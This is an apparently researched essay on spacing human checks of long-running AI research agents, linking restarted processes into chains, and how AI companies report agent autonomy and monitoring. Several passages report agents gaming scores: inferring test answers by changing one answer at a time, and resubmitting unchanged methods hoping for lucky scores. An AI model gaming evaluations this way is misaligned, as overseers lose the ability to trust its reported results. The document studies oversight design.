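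Even in the 50% comparison, the deployment overhang appears smaller than Anthropic's contrast suggested. If agents complete only about half of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, many people who step in probably do so because the agent needs help. Much of the gap between METR's horizons and ordinary use may come from test tasks being tidier than real work.

Some overhang is still likely. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed, since a researcher may correct something the agent was about to notice, or add a preference nobody had mentioned. People approve 97% of permission prompts, so some agents must be stopping overnight to wait for approval they would almost certainly have got. The same agent can still go wrong on another task for lack of advice.

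An AI company could measure the overhang by letting agents finish a random sample of low-risk research tasks without help while staff supervise the rest as usual. If the unaided agents succeeded about as often as the supervised ones, people were stepping in more than they needed to. The company should also compare how much computing each group used, because an agent that wasted a week of training before succeeding would still have been worth interrupting.

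## Choosing how far apart human checks should be

The best interval between human checks balances the effort of checking against the work wasted before someone notices a mistake. It depends on how much effort each check takes, how often work goes wrong, and how much work a mistake ruins before someone finds it. Computer engineers solved a very similar problem in the 1970s, and their formula gives a useful first estimate for agents.

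### The square-root rule

Long computations on large machines periodically save their state as a checkpoint. After a crash, the machine can restart from the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since. Saving too often or too rarely wastes time. J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval between checkpoints in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of Young's formula, which also applies to human checks.

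Suppose that a check costs C, that an agent's work derails on average once every M, and that a person checks after every stretch of work of length T. Checking then costs C/T per unit of working time. A derailment can happen at any point in the interval, so it wastes half an interval on average, and derailments occur at a rate of 1/M. The total cost is

C/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, so −C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives

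T = √(2CM)

If a check takes 10 minutes and work derails every 10 hours, the best interval is √(2 × 10 × 600), or about 110 minutes.

| Time between checks | Cost of checking | Wasted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 1 hour | 17% | 5% | 22% |
| 110 minutes | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 4% | 20% | 24% |

The total share of the agent's working time lost changes slowly near the best interval. Doubling or halving the interval raises that share by only a quarter, so a team doesn't need to know M precisely. If a team has seen four derailments in 40 hours of work, the true M could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 37 hours, but the best interval would only range from about 70 minutes to three and a half hours.

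This calculation treats ten minutes of a researcher's time as worth the same as ten minutes of an agent's work, which is rarely true. At $150 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $25. If the agent's work, including computing, is worth $50 an hour, the check costs as much as 30 minutes of that work, and the best interval rises to just over three hours. If the agent uses processors that cost $1,500 an hour, the interval falls to 35 minutes.

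Two studies have applied similar reasoning to agents. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derived a rule of the Young–Daly type for language-model agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. Its forecasts identified the best interval at every level of checking overhead tested, but a program did the checking. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied human checks spaced by the agent's steps instead of by the clock. Its 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred working that way. Neither study tested people checking research runs that last many hours, so the 110-minute figure is only an illustration.

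### When the simple formula gives the wrong interval

The formula assumes that a person who finds a mistake can keep everything the agent did before it. If the agent saved no intermediate versions, the person may have to discard the whole interval's work. The average loss then doubles, and the best interval becomes √(CM), or about 77 minutes. The total overhead rises from 18% to 26%.

In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) analysed a closely related problem, in which a computer keeps working with corrupted data until a verification step detects the error. Saving several copies between verifications lets the computer return to the last good one, but they found this worthwhile only when saving takes much less time than verifying. Coding agents usually meet that condition, because saving a version of the code takes seconds and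 reviewing it takes minutes. An agent that saves often can therefore go longer between checks, provided the reviewer can identify the last good version.

The formula also assumes that every check finds every mistake. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They also felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the particular fault.

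Suppose each check has a 50% chance of finding a derailment, regardless of what earlier checks missed. A derailment then wastes one and a half intervals on average instead of half of one. The best interval falls to 63 minutes, and the total time lost rises to 32%. With a 20-minute check that found every derailment, the best interval would be 155 minutes, the total time lost would be 26%, and the reviewer would spend less time checking overall. The real advantage of thorough checks is probably larger, because someone who misses a mistake once will often miss it again for the same reason.

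Young's formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that every check takes the same amount of time. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) warns that the failure rate can be hard to estimate. A constant rate is doubtful for agents because the constant-hazard model of task success makes the same assumption and fits METR's results poorly. Intervention counts are also a weak guide to M, because people intervene for reasons other than derailments and miss some derailments.

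The right spacing can also differ between runs of the same agent. *Cadence* (2026) tested an automatic monitor that read a coding agent's recent steps and gave it advice. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without a monitor, it solved 24% with advice every 3 steps but only 14% with advice every 15 steps. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, it did better with less frequent advice. A person who keeps stepping in may similarly disrupt work that is going well, which the formula doesn't account for. It seems sensible to check early when the task is unfamiliar, and to lengthen the intervals after a few checks have found nothing wrong.

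### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people control robots have a related way of thinking about intervals. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define interaction time as the time a person is expected to need to bring the robot back to peak performance. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage:

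fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while ignoring the first, and adding 1 counts the first robot. If an agent can work for 110 minutes between 10-minute checks, the formula gives 110/10 + 1 = 12 agents.

Treating the 110 minutes as neglect time is a simplification, because 110 minutes is the interval with the lowest cost, while neglect time depends on how much decline a person will accept. A long neglect time also doesn't necessarily mean an agent is capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be neglected for longer if it moves more slowly. In machine-learning research, a slower cluster could let one person supervise more agents without increasing the amount of research done.

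Twelve agents is an upper limit that few people could reach. It assumes that the agents' tasks are independent and that the researcher spends all 120 minutes of each cycle checking, so one overlong check delays every agent after it. Switching between agents also takes time, because the researcher has to remember what each one was doing. If that added five minutes to every check, the limit would fall to eight.

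Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each agent in the example waited ten minutes on average, one person could supervise only six. In a simulation with four drones per operator, including waiting time lowered the predicted limit by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. Even with a highly automated system that needed operators only for exceptions, the limit fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would by itself cut the example from twelve agents to eight.

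Developers who run several coding agents at once usually supervise only a few. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who often ran several agents at once. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at a time. The most anyone had actively run was eight, although one developer also described handing small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) similarly reported running three to eight.

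If these developers were working at their limit, three agents per person would imply a neglect time only twice the interaction time. Many of them had started extra sessions to fill the time while they waited for one agent to finish, not to run as many as they could. But all 14 said coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort, and the signals they most often missed were errors and requests for clarification. Some found out only later that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

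Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. Participants completed work at a 63% higher rate in short tasks and, on average, supervised one more agent at their peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Checks are meant to let people judge the work, and the dashboard therefore seems to have helped with that less than it reduced waiting time.

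### Checks by the clock and checks at events

When checks come every 110 minutes, one can fall just after an agent has started an expensive job on the wrong data. Reviewers can instead check before particular events, such as starting a large training run or merging the agent's code into the shared codebase. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checks where the evidence shows that stepping in can still change the outcome.

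A check before a single large commitment is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a failure, multiplied by the cost of that failure, exceeds the cost of the check. For a $25 check before a $2,000 training run, that chance only has to exceed 1.25%. The same check before a $20 test run would cost more than it could save.

Some decisions also need a person because they are hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues list some that a company could reserve for people, such as approving a costly training run, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of agents. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly favours human review of irreversible or high-stakes actions, while routine work within agreed limits continues without it. Keeping review requests rare also limits approval fatigue.

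Event-based checks suit machine-learning research because agents spend a lot of time waiting. In the middle of an eight-hour training job, a reviewer may find no new decisions to examine. Timed checks are still useful for mistakes that keep wasting computing power, but automatic alerts can catch some of those, for example by detecting a sudden rise in loss. If alerts promptly caught three quarters of derailments, humans would need to catch one every 40 hours instead of every 10, and the best interval between human checks would double to about 220 minutes.

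Event-based checks require someone to anticipate the events, so an agent that slowly drifts away from the research question may never trigger one. The quality of the triggers also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's, perhaps because the second system's doubtful cases were easier to identify.

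Many deployed systems limit the number of steps instead. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A step limit works badly for research agents because ten steps could take a minute, or several days if each one launches a long training job.

The best arrangement is probably to require approval before expensive or irreversible actions, with scheduled checks as a backstop. Approval requests can still arrive when nobody is available. If an agent asks to merge its code at 02:00 and nobody responds until 08:30, it loses six and a half hours unless it has been given other work it can safely do in the meantime.

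Nights also change the cost of a check, since waking up takes far more out of a researcher than ten minutes at a desk. If the researcher in the overnight example counted a check in the small hours as costing three hours of work, the formula would put the best interval at almost eight hours. But the formula is unreliable for intervals this long, because it is accurate only when the interval is much shorter than the time between derailments. A more exact calculation for a 14-hour night, with derailments every 10 hours on average, gives these results:

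| Checks during the night | Average work wasted |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 hours |
| One at 22:30 | 4.4 hours |
| One at 01:30 | 3.9 hours |

The calculation assumes that each check finds any derailment and puts the agent back on course. A check at 01:30 is best because it splits the night in half, but a check at 22:30 gives more than 80% of that benefit without keeping anyone up. It would have to be more thorough than the glance at the loss curves in the overnight example.

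### Allowing for slow responses

A problem can continue after it has been found. Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure called time-to-review-and-patch, which adds up the delays before the alert, the human review and the remedy. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the total was 2 hours 48 minutes, most of it between the review and the remedy.

If people rely on their own checks instead of a monitor, a derailment runs until the next check, which is 55 minutes away on average when checks are 110 minutes apart. If the remedy then took as long as it did in OpenAI's incident, the derailment would continue for another two and a half hours. Checking twice as often would save about 27 minutes per derailment, whereas pausing the agent as soon as a reviewer suspected a problem could save most of the two and a half hours. The drawback is that the agent would also stop for false alarms.

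A fixed response delay increases the loss from each derailment, but it doesn't change the checking interval with the lowest average loss. With a delay of D, the average loss is C/T + (T/2 + D)/M. D/M doesn't depend on the interval T, so the best interval is still √(2CM). Aupy and colleagues reach the same result for delays in detecting computer errors. Saxena and colleagues conclude instead that the interval should be slightly longer than a long detection delay, but their formula leads to that result by counting any delay shorter than the interval as zero.

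Response delay affects spacing when a team limits how long a problem may continue. Suppose no faulty job may run for more than four hours. If review starts three minutes after a check finds a problem, and the remedy takes another two and a half hours, checks can be at most 87 minutes apart. If review and remedy together take 30 minutes, checks can be three and a half hours apart. If the response alone takes longer than the limit, no spacing is short enough, and the agent needs an automatic stop or human approval before it acts.

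Delays also grow when many things go wrong at once. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, though they accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. A team that bases its check intervals on typical response times would then check too rarely when problems were most common. Using the slowest response times it has recorded, including those at night and on weekends, would be safer.

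## Finding restarts, chained runs and parallel agents

To decide when an agent is due for a check, a team has to know how long the agent has worked without human input. The start time of the current process often doesn't show this, because a script, a timer or another agent may have started the process long after a person last gave an instruction. A series of processes started this way, with no human input between them, forms a chain.

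### How work continues without a person

Compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation, is the mildest kind of break and shouldn't count as a restart. The agent may lose a detail that the summary leaves out, but the same process normally continues.

A restart script begins a new process each time the old one exits. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) includes a very simple one, which runs Claude Code with a fixed prompt in an endless loop. Each session began in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) with no memory of the previous one, so the instructions told agents to keep progress files up to date to show the next session where the work stood. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program that ran it.

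Timers can wake an agent even when it has nothing to do, and many of these wake-ups are probably trivial. In its study of tool calls on the public API, Anthropic found a group of routine system checks that agents made during scheduled "heartbeats". On ten-point scales, these calls averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

A finished training job can also start a process, as it did for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. The agent's own log would show one process ending and another starting hours later, but not that the two are connected. The scheduler's record of who submitted the job shows the connection.

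An agent can also launch other agents while it is still running, so a chain can branch. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature that lets a lead agent assign work to several other agents, which research, debug and build in parallel. Anthropic says its agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents. If the first agent exits before the agents it launched, the chain continues until the last of them stops.

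Restarts also differ in whether the new process resumes the old conversation or starts a new one with only notes and code. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a test of CORAL, a research system that resumes each agent's conversation after every restart. The task was to speed up a program for graphics processors. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens. The agents then repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, although CORAL kept prompting and restarting them until they had used a billion tokens. In 98% of the last 1,500 sessions, they made no tool calls.

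Zhang and colleagues blame the resumed conversations, because a restarted agent picked up where it had decided to stop and mostly made the same decision again. Their own system starts every process with a new conversation and supplies the current code, recent results and an assignment. It achieved the best final result on every task they tried. Fresh starts explain only part of this, because a separate agent also decided which experiments to run, and removing its assignments slowed progress too.

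### Two opposite errors

Counting each process separately makes a long unattended chain look short. The overnight example would count as seven two-hour runs. Carlini's project used 16 agents and nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted only about 2.7 hours.

The opposite error is to quote the whole span as if it were one sustained effort. By that measure, the CORAL run shows great endurance, although 77% of its tokens came after the last improvement. The 14-hour span in the overnight example shows that an agent can work for two hours and that a script can restart it six times, but not that an agent can follow a plan for 14 hours.

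Work can be continuous despite restarts, just as a person can spend a month on one project while stopping to sleep and relying on notes. A better test of continuity is whether later processes built on earlier ones, for instance by starting from their code and avoiding experiments that had already failed. An analyst could examine a sample of restarts and report how often the new process built on earlier work.

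The span suits questions about oversight, and the longest single process suits questions about the agent's endurance. If a report gives only one, readers may use it for both.

### A procedure for linking processes

No standard procedure exists for deciding which processes belong together. The one proposed below uses only facts that a log can contain.

1. Record what started each process: a person, a script, a timer, a finished job or another agent.
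2. Draw a link from the starter to the process it started. If a script replaced a process that had exited, link the old process to the new one. If a finished job triggered the new process, link it to the process that submitted the job.
3. Cut the link wherever a person gave input. If the input arrived while a process was running, split that process at that moment.
4. For each chain, report the span from its start to its end, the number of restarts, the longest single process and the agent-hours.

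Approvals are human input, so they cut the chain as well. If they are frequent, the team should also give the figures without them.

In the overnight example, the researcher's answer at 18:30 starts a new chain, so the agent's work before 18:20 belongs to an earlier one. The answer starts one process, and the script starts six more. The researcher glances at the dashboard at 22:30 but gives no input, so the chain continues.

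Now suppose that the first agent launches three others as soon as it starts, and that the script restarts all four every two hours.

| | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| Processes | 7 | 28 |
| Restarts | 6 | 24 |
| Longest single process | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Agent-hours | 14 | 56 |

The researcher starts one of the 28 processes, the first agent starts three, and the script starts the other 24. Calling this "56 hours of autonomous research" would be misleading, because no agent worked for 56 hours and the researcher was away for only 14. If each agent spent 8 hours waiting for training jobs, as in the original example, only 24 of the 56 agent-hours were active work.

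Whether an agent's process stays open while it waits affects every figure except the span. For example, an agent might work for 10 minutes, wait three hours for a job and then work for another 10 minutes. If its process stays open throughout, the chain has no restarts, and the longest process and the agent-hours are both 3 hours 20 minutes. If the agent exits and a signal restarts it, the chain has one restart, a longest process of 10 minutes and a third of an agent-hour. The span is the same in both cases because the person is absent for 3 hours 20 minutes.

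When a person contacts only one of several parallel agents, the gap between contacts can be shorter for the group than for most of its agents. If the researcher had corrected one of the four agents at 22:30, that agent's night would have split into 4 hours and 10 hours, while the other three would still have gone 14 hours without input. Those three would account for 42 of the 56 agent-hours, even though the researcher never went more than 10 hours without instructing some agent. A report should give the gap for each agent as well as for the group, because a correction to one agent may do nothing about a bug in another's code.

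A person can also redirect every agent at once by changing the tests or instructions they share, without messaging any of them. Such a change should break every chain it affects when it takes effect. Otherwise, a researcher could steer a project every day and still report weeks without human input.

### What the logs need to contain

The procedure needs each process's identifier, its start and end times, the identifier of whatever started it, and a record of whether a person or a program wrote each message. For machine-learning research, it also needs the job numbers from the cluster's scheduler. These records are often stored in different places, and a short restart script may not save any of them.

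Small choices in a script can erase the record of a restart. The loop that Carlini published names each log file after the current version of the code. If a session ended without saving a new version, the next session would reuse the file name and overwrite the first log. Adding the start time to the file name would prevent this.

A company that only supplies the model may be unable to reconstruct a chain of runs. Anthropic says it can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it had to study its API traffic as individual tool calls. Even in Claude Code, where it can follow whole workflows, a session identifier alone wouldn't show whether a person or a script had opened the session. The operator who runs the script is best placed to record that.

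AI companies that study their own research face fewer obstacles, because they control the model, the harness and the cluster. But they run too many agents to link processes by hand. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

Timing is an unreliable way to link processes when the log doesn't record what started them. Linking any two processes that ran in the same folder less than five minutes apart would work for the overnight script, but it would break the chain whenever an agent exited during a long training job. Extending the limit to a day would connect those processes, but also many that a person had started separately.

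When it is unclear whether a person or a script started a process, it is safer to calculate the span under each assumption. If the record for the 22:30 restart in the overnight example were missing, assuming a person started it would give two chains of 4 and 10 hours, while assuming a script did would give one chain of 14 hours. Publishing both figures, with the share of processes whose starter is unknown, lets readers see how much the result depends on that assumption.

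### Four projects with many agents

AI companies have described several long projects in which agents worked in parallel. In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a team of agents that wrote a compiler. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported an experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weak one. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published in September, describes the largest of these projects.

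The agent-hours in the table are upper limits that assume every agent ran throughout, except for the 800 hours that Wen and colleagues reported.

| Project | Span | Agents at once | Restarts | Agent-hours | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Two weeks | 16 | Nearly 2,000 sessions | 5,400 | Set the goal; changed the tests during the project |
| Wen and colleagues | Five days | 9 | Not given | 800 | Chose the problem, the score and the starting directions |
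| Chen and colleagues | Up to 48 hours for each behaviour | 5 | About 30 sessions per agent | 240 for each behaviour | Chose the behaviours, the tests and the rules |
| OpenAI | 88 hours | About 10,000 | Not given | 880,000 | Moved agents, sent new prompts and changed the model |

These spans are project lengths, and only some of them may be unattended intervals. Carlini's agents worked without active human intervention in the sense that nobody directed each session, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and tools around them. He watched for mistakes and wrote new tests in response, and near the end he added automatic checks because new features kept breaking old ones. By the procedure above, each of these changes would start new chains. The longest stretch without human input was therefore probably much shorter than two weeks, but the published account doesn't date the changes, so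 outsiders can't calculate it.

The compiler project also shows that agent-hours can add up without matching progress. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini writes that having 16 agents didn't help at that stage. The project was using 16 agent-hours every hour for roughly the progress of one agent. He solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files in each test, so that different agents found different bugs.

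Wen and colleagues' nine agents ran for a total of 800 hours. Anthropic's announcement of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, gives both this total and the project's length of five days. Running nonstop, the agents would have reached 1,080 hours, so they ran for about three quarters of the available time, or 89 hours each on average. A single agent would have needed more than a month to run for 800 hours.

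Anthropic has said that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played in the April project. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each received a different, loosely described research direction with nine that received none. The agents without directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. So a few sentences typed before launch influenced the work for days, and a count of human inputs after launch would miss that influence.

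It is also unclear whether the five days formed one unattended chain, because the published account lists neither restarts nor human inputs. The researchers could watch experiments and launch new ones from a dashboard, and they had reason to look, because the agents found ways to raise their scores that none of the researchers had predicted. These included working out the correct answers to some test questions by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose.

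Chen and colleagues describe their restarts more fully. In each session, an agent read the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and had the result scored. It then restarted with a memory file of what it had already tried. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each behaviour. Five agents working for 48 hours would have had about an hour and a half per method, so the 48-hour runs consisted of many short projects that shared a record.

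The study's hours are also easy to compare wrongly, because both sides involved several workers. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Five agents worked at once, for a total of up to 32 agent-hours. The 28 researchers were spread over seven of the behaviours, so each behaviour had four researchers on average, with up to 32 hours between them. The two sides therefore had about the same total working time, although only the agents could test and revise their methods.

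Some of the agents' sessions added hours but no research. An AI monitor reviewing the records after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by luck. Another AI monitor had to approve the code before each training run, but neither monitor is a human touchpoint. Chen and colleagues also ran teams of 12 agents for a week on two larger models, possibly about 2,000 agent-hours per model.

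OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project had by far the most agents and the clearest human steering. During the 88 hours, staff moved agents from other problems, gave them the solution to a related problem and switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from different groups and sent them out in new prompts. Sending a prompt counts as human input even if an AI wrote most of it, so the 88 hours were not one unattended chain. The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is probably too high, since some agents joined partway through. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours, which a report should list separately.

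### One long run or several short ones

Restarting an agent deliberately can also improve its results. In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks with budgets of several hours. Agents often did better when they split the budget into several short attempts and kept the best one. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise this result more cautiously in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, saying that the best number of attempts depended on the agent.

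Splitting still helps in some cases, but newer evidence suggests much of the benefit comes from using time agents would otherwise leave unused. Zheng and colleagues studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent itself ended 66% of the runs, typically after using about a third of the budget. It nearly always reported that it had finished, but similar runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average.

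Because AutoLab had scored the intermediate versions, Zheng and colleagues could calculate how other restart rules would have done. Starting a fresh attempt whenever the agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points. Taking time from an agent that was still working to make a fresh attempt lost 5.8 points. Even when an agent had made no progress for 30% of its budget, letting it continue was better than starting over. The same rules gave similar results on a second benchmark with longer software tasks.

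These calculations assume that a new attempt starts from scratch. A script that passes on code and notes, like the one in the overnight example, throws away much less, so restarting a working agent may lose less than 5.8 points. The restart may also gain less, because the new process inherits the old one's mistakes.

Other studies also find diminishing returns from long attempts. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains on research tasks typically levelled off after about nine hours, and the agents spent much of the remaining time on retries and debugging. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours for each attempt at a machine-learning task, but on average they used far less. Raising the limit beyond three hours per attempt did little to improve the best result from several attempts.

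A simple formula explains when several attempts are better than one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, assume that the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a large number of attempts N, the expected best score is approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Doubling the length of every attempt halves N, which lowers the second term, so longer attempts help only if they raise the mean by more than that loss. On a task of classifying points in a network, the mean would have had to rise by about 3.4 points to justify going from 6 hours to 12, but it rose by only 0.7, from 52.0 to 52.7.

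Two agents working together for 6 hours used the same 12 agent-hours and scored 5.4 points higher on average than a single 6-hour agent. This comparison covers only one task, but it shows that better results can come with a shorter span. If a company moved from single agents to pairs, its runs might become half as long while its research improved.

Agent-hours don't predict results well either. Wang and colleagues gave 100 agents 12 hours each on 12 tasks. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes, beat 100 independent agents on ten of the tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. The researchers also tried one team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four. All three arrangements used the same number of agent-hours. Automatic scoring made it easy to pick the best attempt. With open-ended research, a person would have to compare ten results, which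 could take longer than reading one.

Some newer systems combine long runs with fresh attempts. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) starts four agents from scratch and continues with the most successful one. When a third of the budget is spent, and again at two thirds, it branches from the best version so far and keeps only the best branch. Zheng and colleagues report that this beat both a single long run and separate attempts with the same computing budget. The abandoned branches still count toward agent-hours. Each branch receives about 6% of the budget, so the three agents dropped in the first round alone use about 18%.

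Zheng and colleagues recommend recording why each run ended, and a chain needs the same information for every restart. In the overnight example, a timer ended each process after two hours, possibly in the middle of useful work. If the agent had instead declared itself finished six times and a script had restarted it each time, the span, the number of restarts and the agent-hours could all be the same. But without the script, that agent would have stopped by 20:30, so the other 12 hours would have resulted from the restarts.

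## Reporting the figures so that outsiders can compare and check them

A team can reconstruct its own chains from its logs, but outsiders have only what the company publishes. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed metrics for AI companies to report about agents in AI research. In September, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and OpenAI published figures comparing agents' working time with people's. In November, Pistillo and colleagues proposed that companies report measures of how far they have handed over review and decisions to agents.

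| Source | Main measures | Run length? | Time between touchpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Researchers' time, agents' permissions, incidents, computing | No | Only a rough average |
| Anthropic | Automation levels, monitoring of agents, computing | No | No |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday, success and intervention by task length | No | Whether people intervened, but not when |
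| Pistillo and colleagues | Planted flaws that reviewers miss, response times, decisions reserved for people | No | Only the delay after a problem occurs |

### Current proposals and disclosures

Of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, researchers' time allocation comes closest to measuring touchpoints. If a researcher spends two hours a day supervising agents that run for 25 hours in total, each agent-hour gets about five minutes of attention. That average could mean a five-minute check every hour or a 40-minute check after each eight-hour run. It can also be hard to decide what counts as supervision. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees increasingly do "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing.

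Chan and colleagues also want companies to track lists of agents' permissions. A list could show that an agent is permitted to work all night without approval, but not whether anyone lets it do so in practice. They suggest that companies share some sensitive metrics only with auditors or key government decision makers, and say that governments could combine confidential reports into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they would work poorly for run lengths because outsiders could not tell whether a change came from longer runs or from one company's new definition of a run.

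Anthropic measures automation on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, agents do large parts of the work under close direction, while people make decisions and put the parts together. At level 4, agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. In August 2026, Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

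IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. The company compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Each detailed category has about 40 tasks on average, so the overall share is probably much more reliable than the share for any one category. The grader may also repeat the agents' mistakes because it comes from the same model family.

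The levels describe who does the work and who directs it, so they don't show how often people check on the agent. A researcher who asks an agent to compare two learning-rate schedules could be using it at level 4 whether they look in every half hour or go home for 14 hours.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that an overall share can also hide projects that run almost without people. If a company had 100 equally large lines of research, a 26% share could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in each line, or that they lead every task in 26 lines and none in the other 74. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each kind of task and flag any line of research in which agents lead every task.

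Anthropic counts about 30,000 agents at work at any one time. If it also published how many it starts per hour, outsiders could calculate how long its agents run on average. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of agents running equals the number started per hour multiplied by their average running time in hours. A company could keep 30,000 agents running by starting 30,000 an hour that last one hour each, or 3,000 an hour that last ten. The number of starts would not be enough to calculate the time between human contacts.

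The monitoring figures mostly concern automatic checks. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand for a closer look. People review about 50 transcripts each week, from which Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human safety reviewers see at most about one in a million. The researchers who launched the agents may have read many of the others.

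### What 3.1 agent-workdays could mean

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 agent-hours, for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that the number is a total of running time, although it may sound like extra researchers.

The 24.8 agent-hours in August could have been about 25 one-hour runs or three runs of just over eight hours. A person could have checked the short runs every ten minutes or left the long ones alone all night. In November the figure was 5.7 workdays, or 45.6 agent-hours. The 84% increase could have come entirely from more agents working at once, with no run lasting longer than in August.

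According to OpenAI, by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at the company regularly ran up more than 60 agent-hours in a day. Even if their agents ran for all 24 hours, each of these users must have had more than two running in parallel on average.

Readers also can't infer much about a typical researcher from the average. An average of 24.8 agent-hours could come from nine researchers with 8 hours each and one with 176. In August, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of AI output a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day in November.

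Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Anthropic's 6-to-1 ratio of agents' hours to employees' hours in August was nearly twice OpenAI's. But Anthropic's figure covers interactive agents across the company, while OpenAI's covers agents in its research organisation, including those used by managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI also says its usage data cover most but not all tools, so better coverage alone could raise its ratio.

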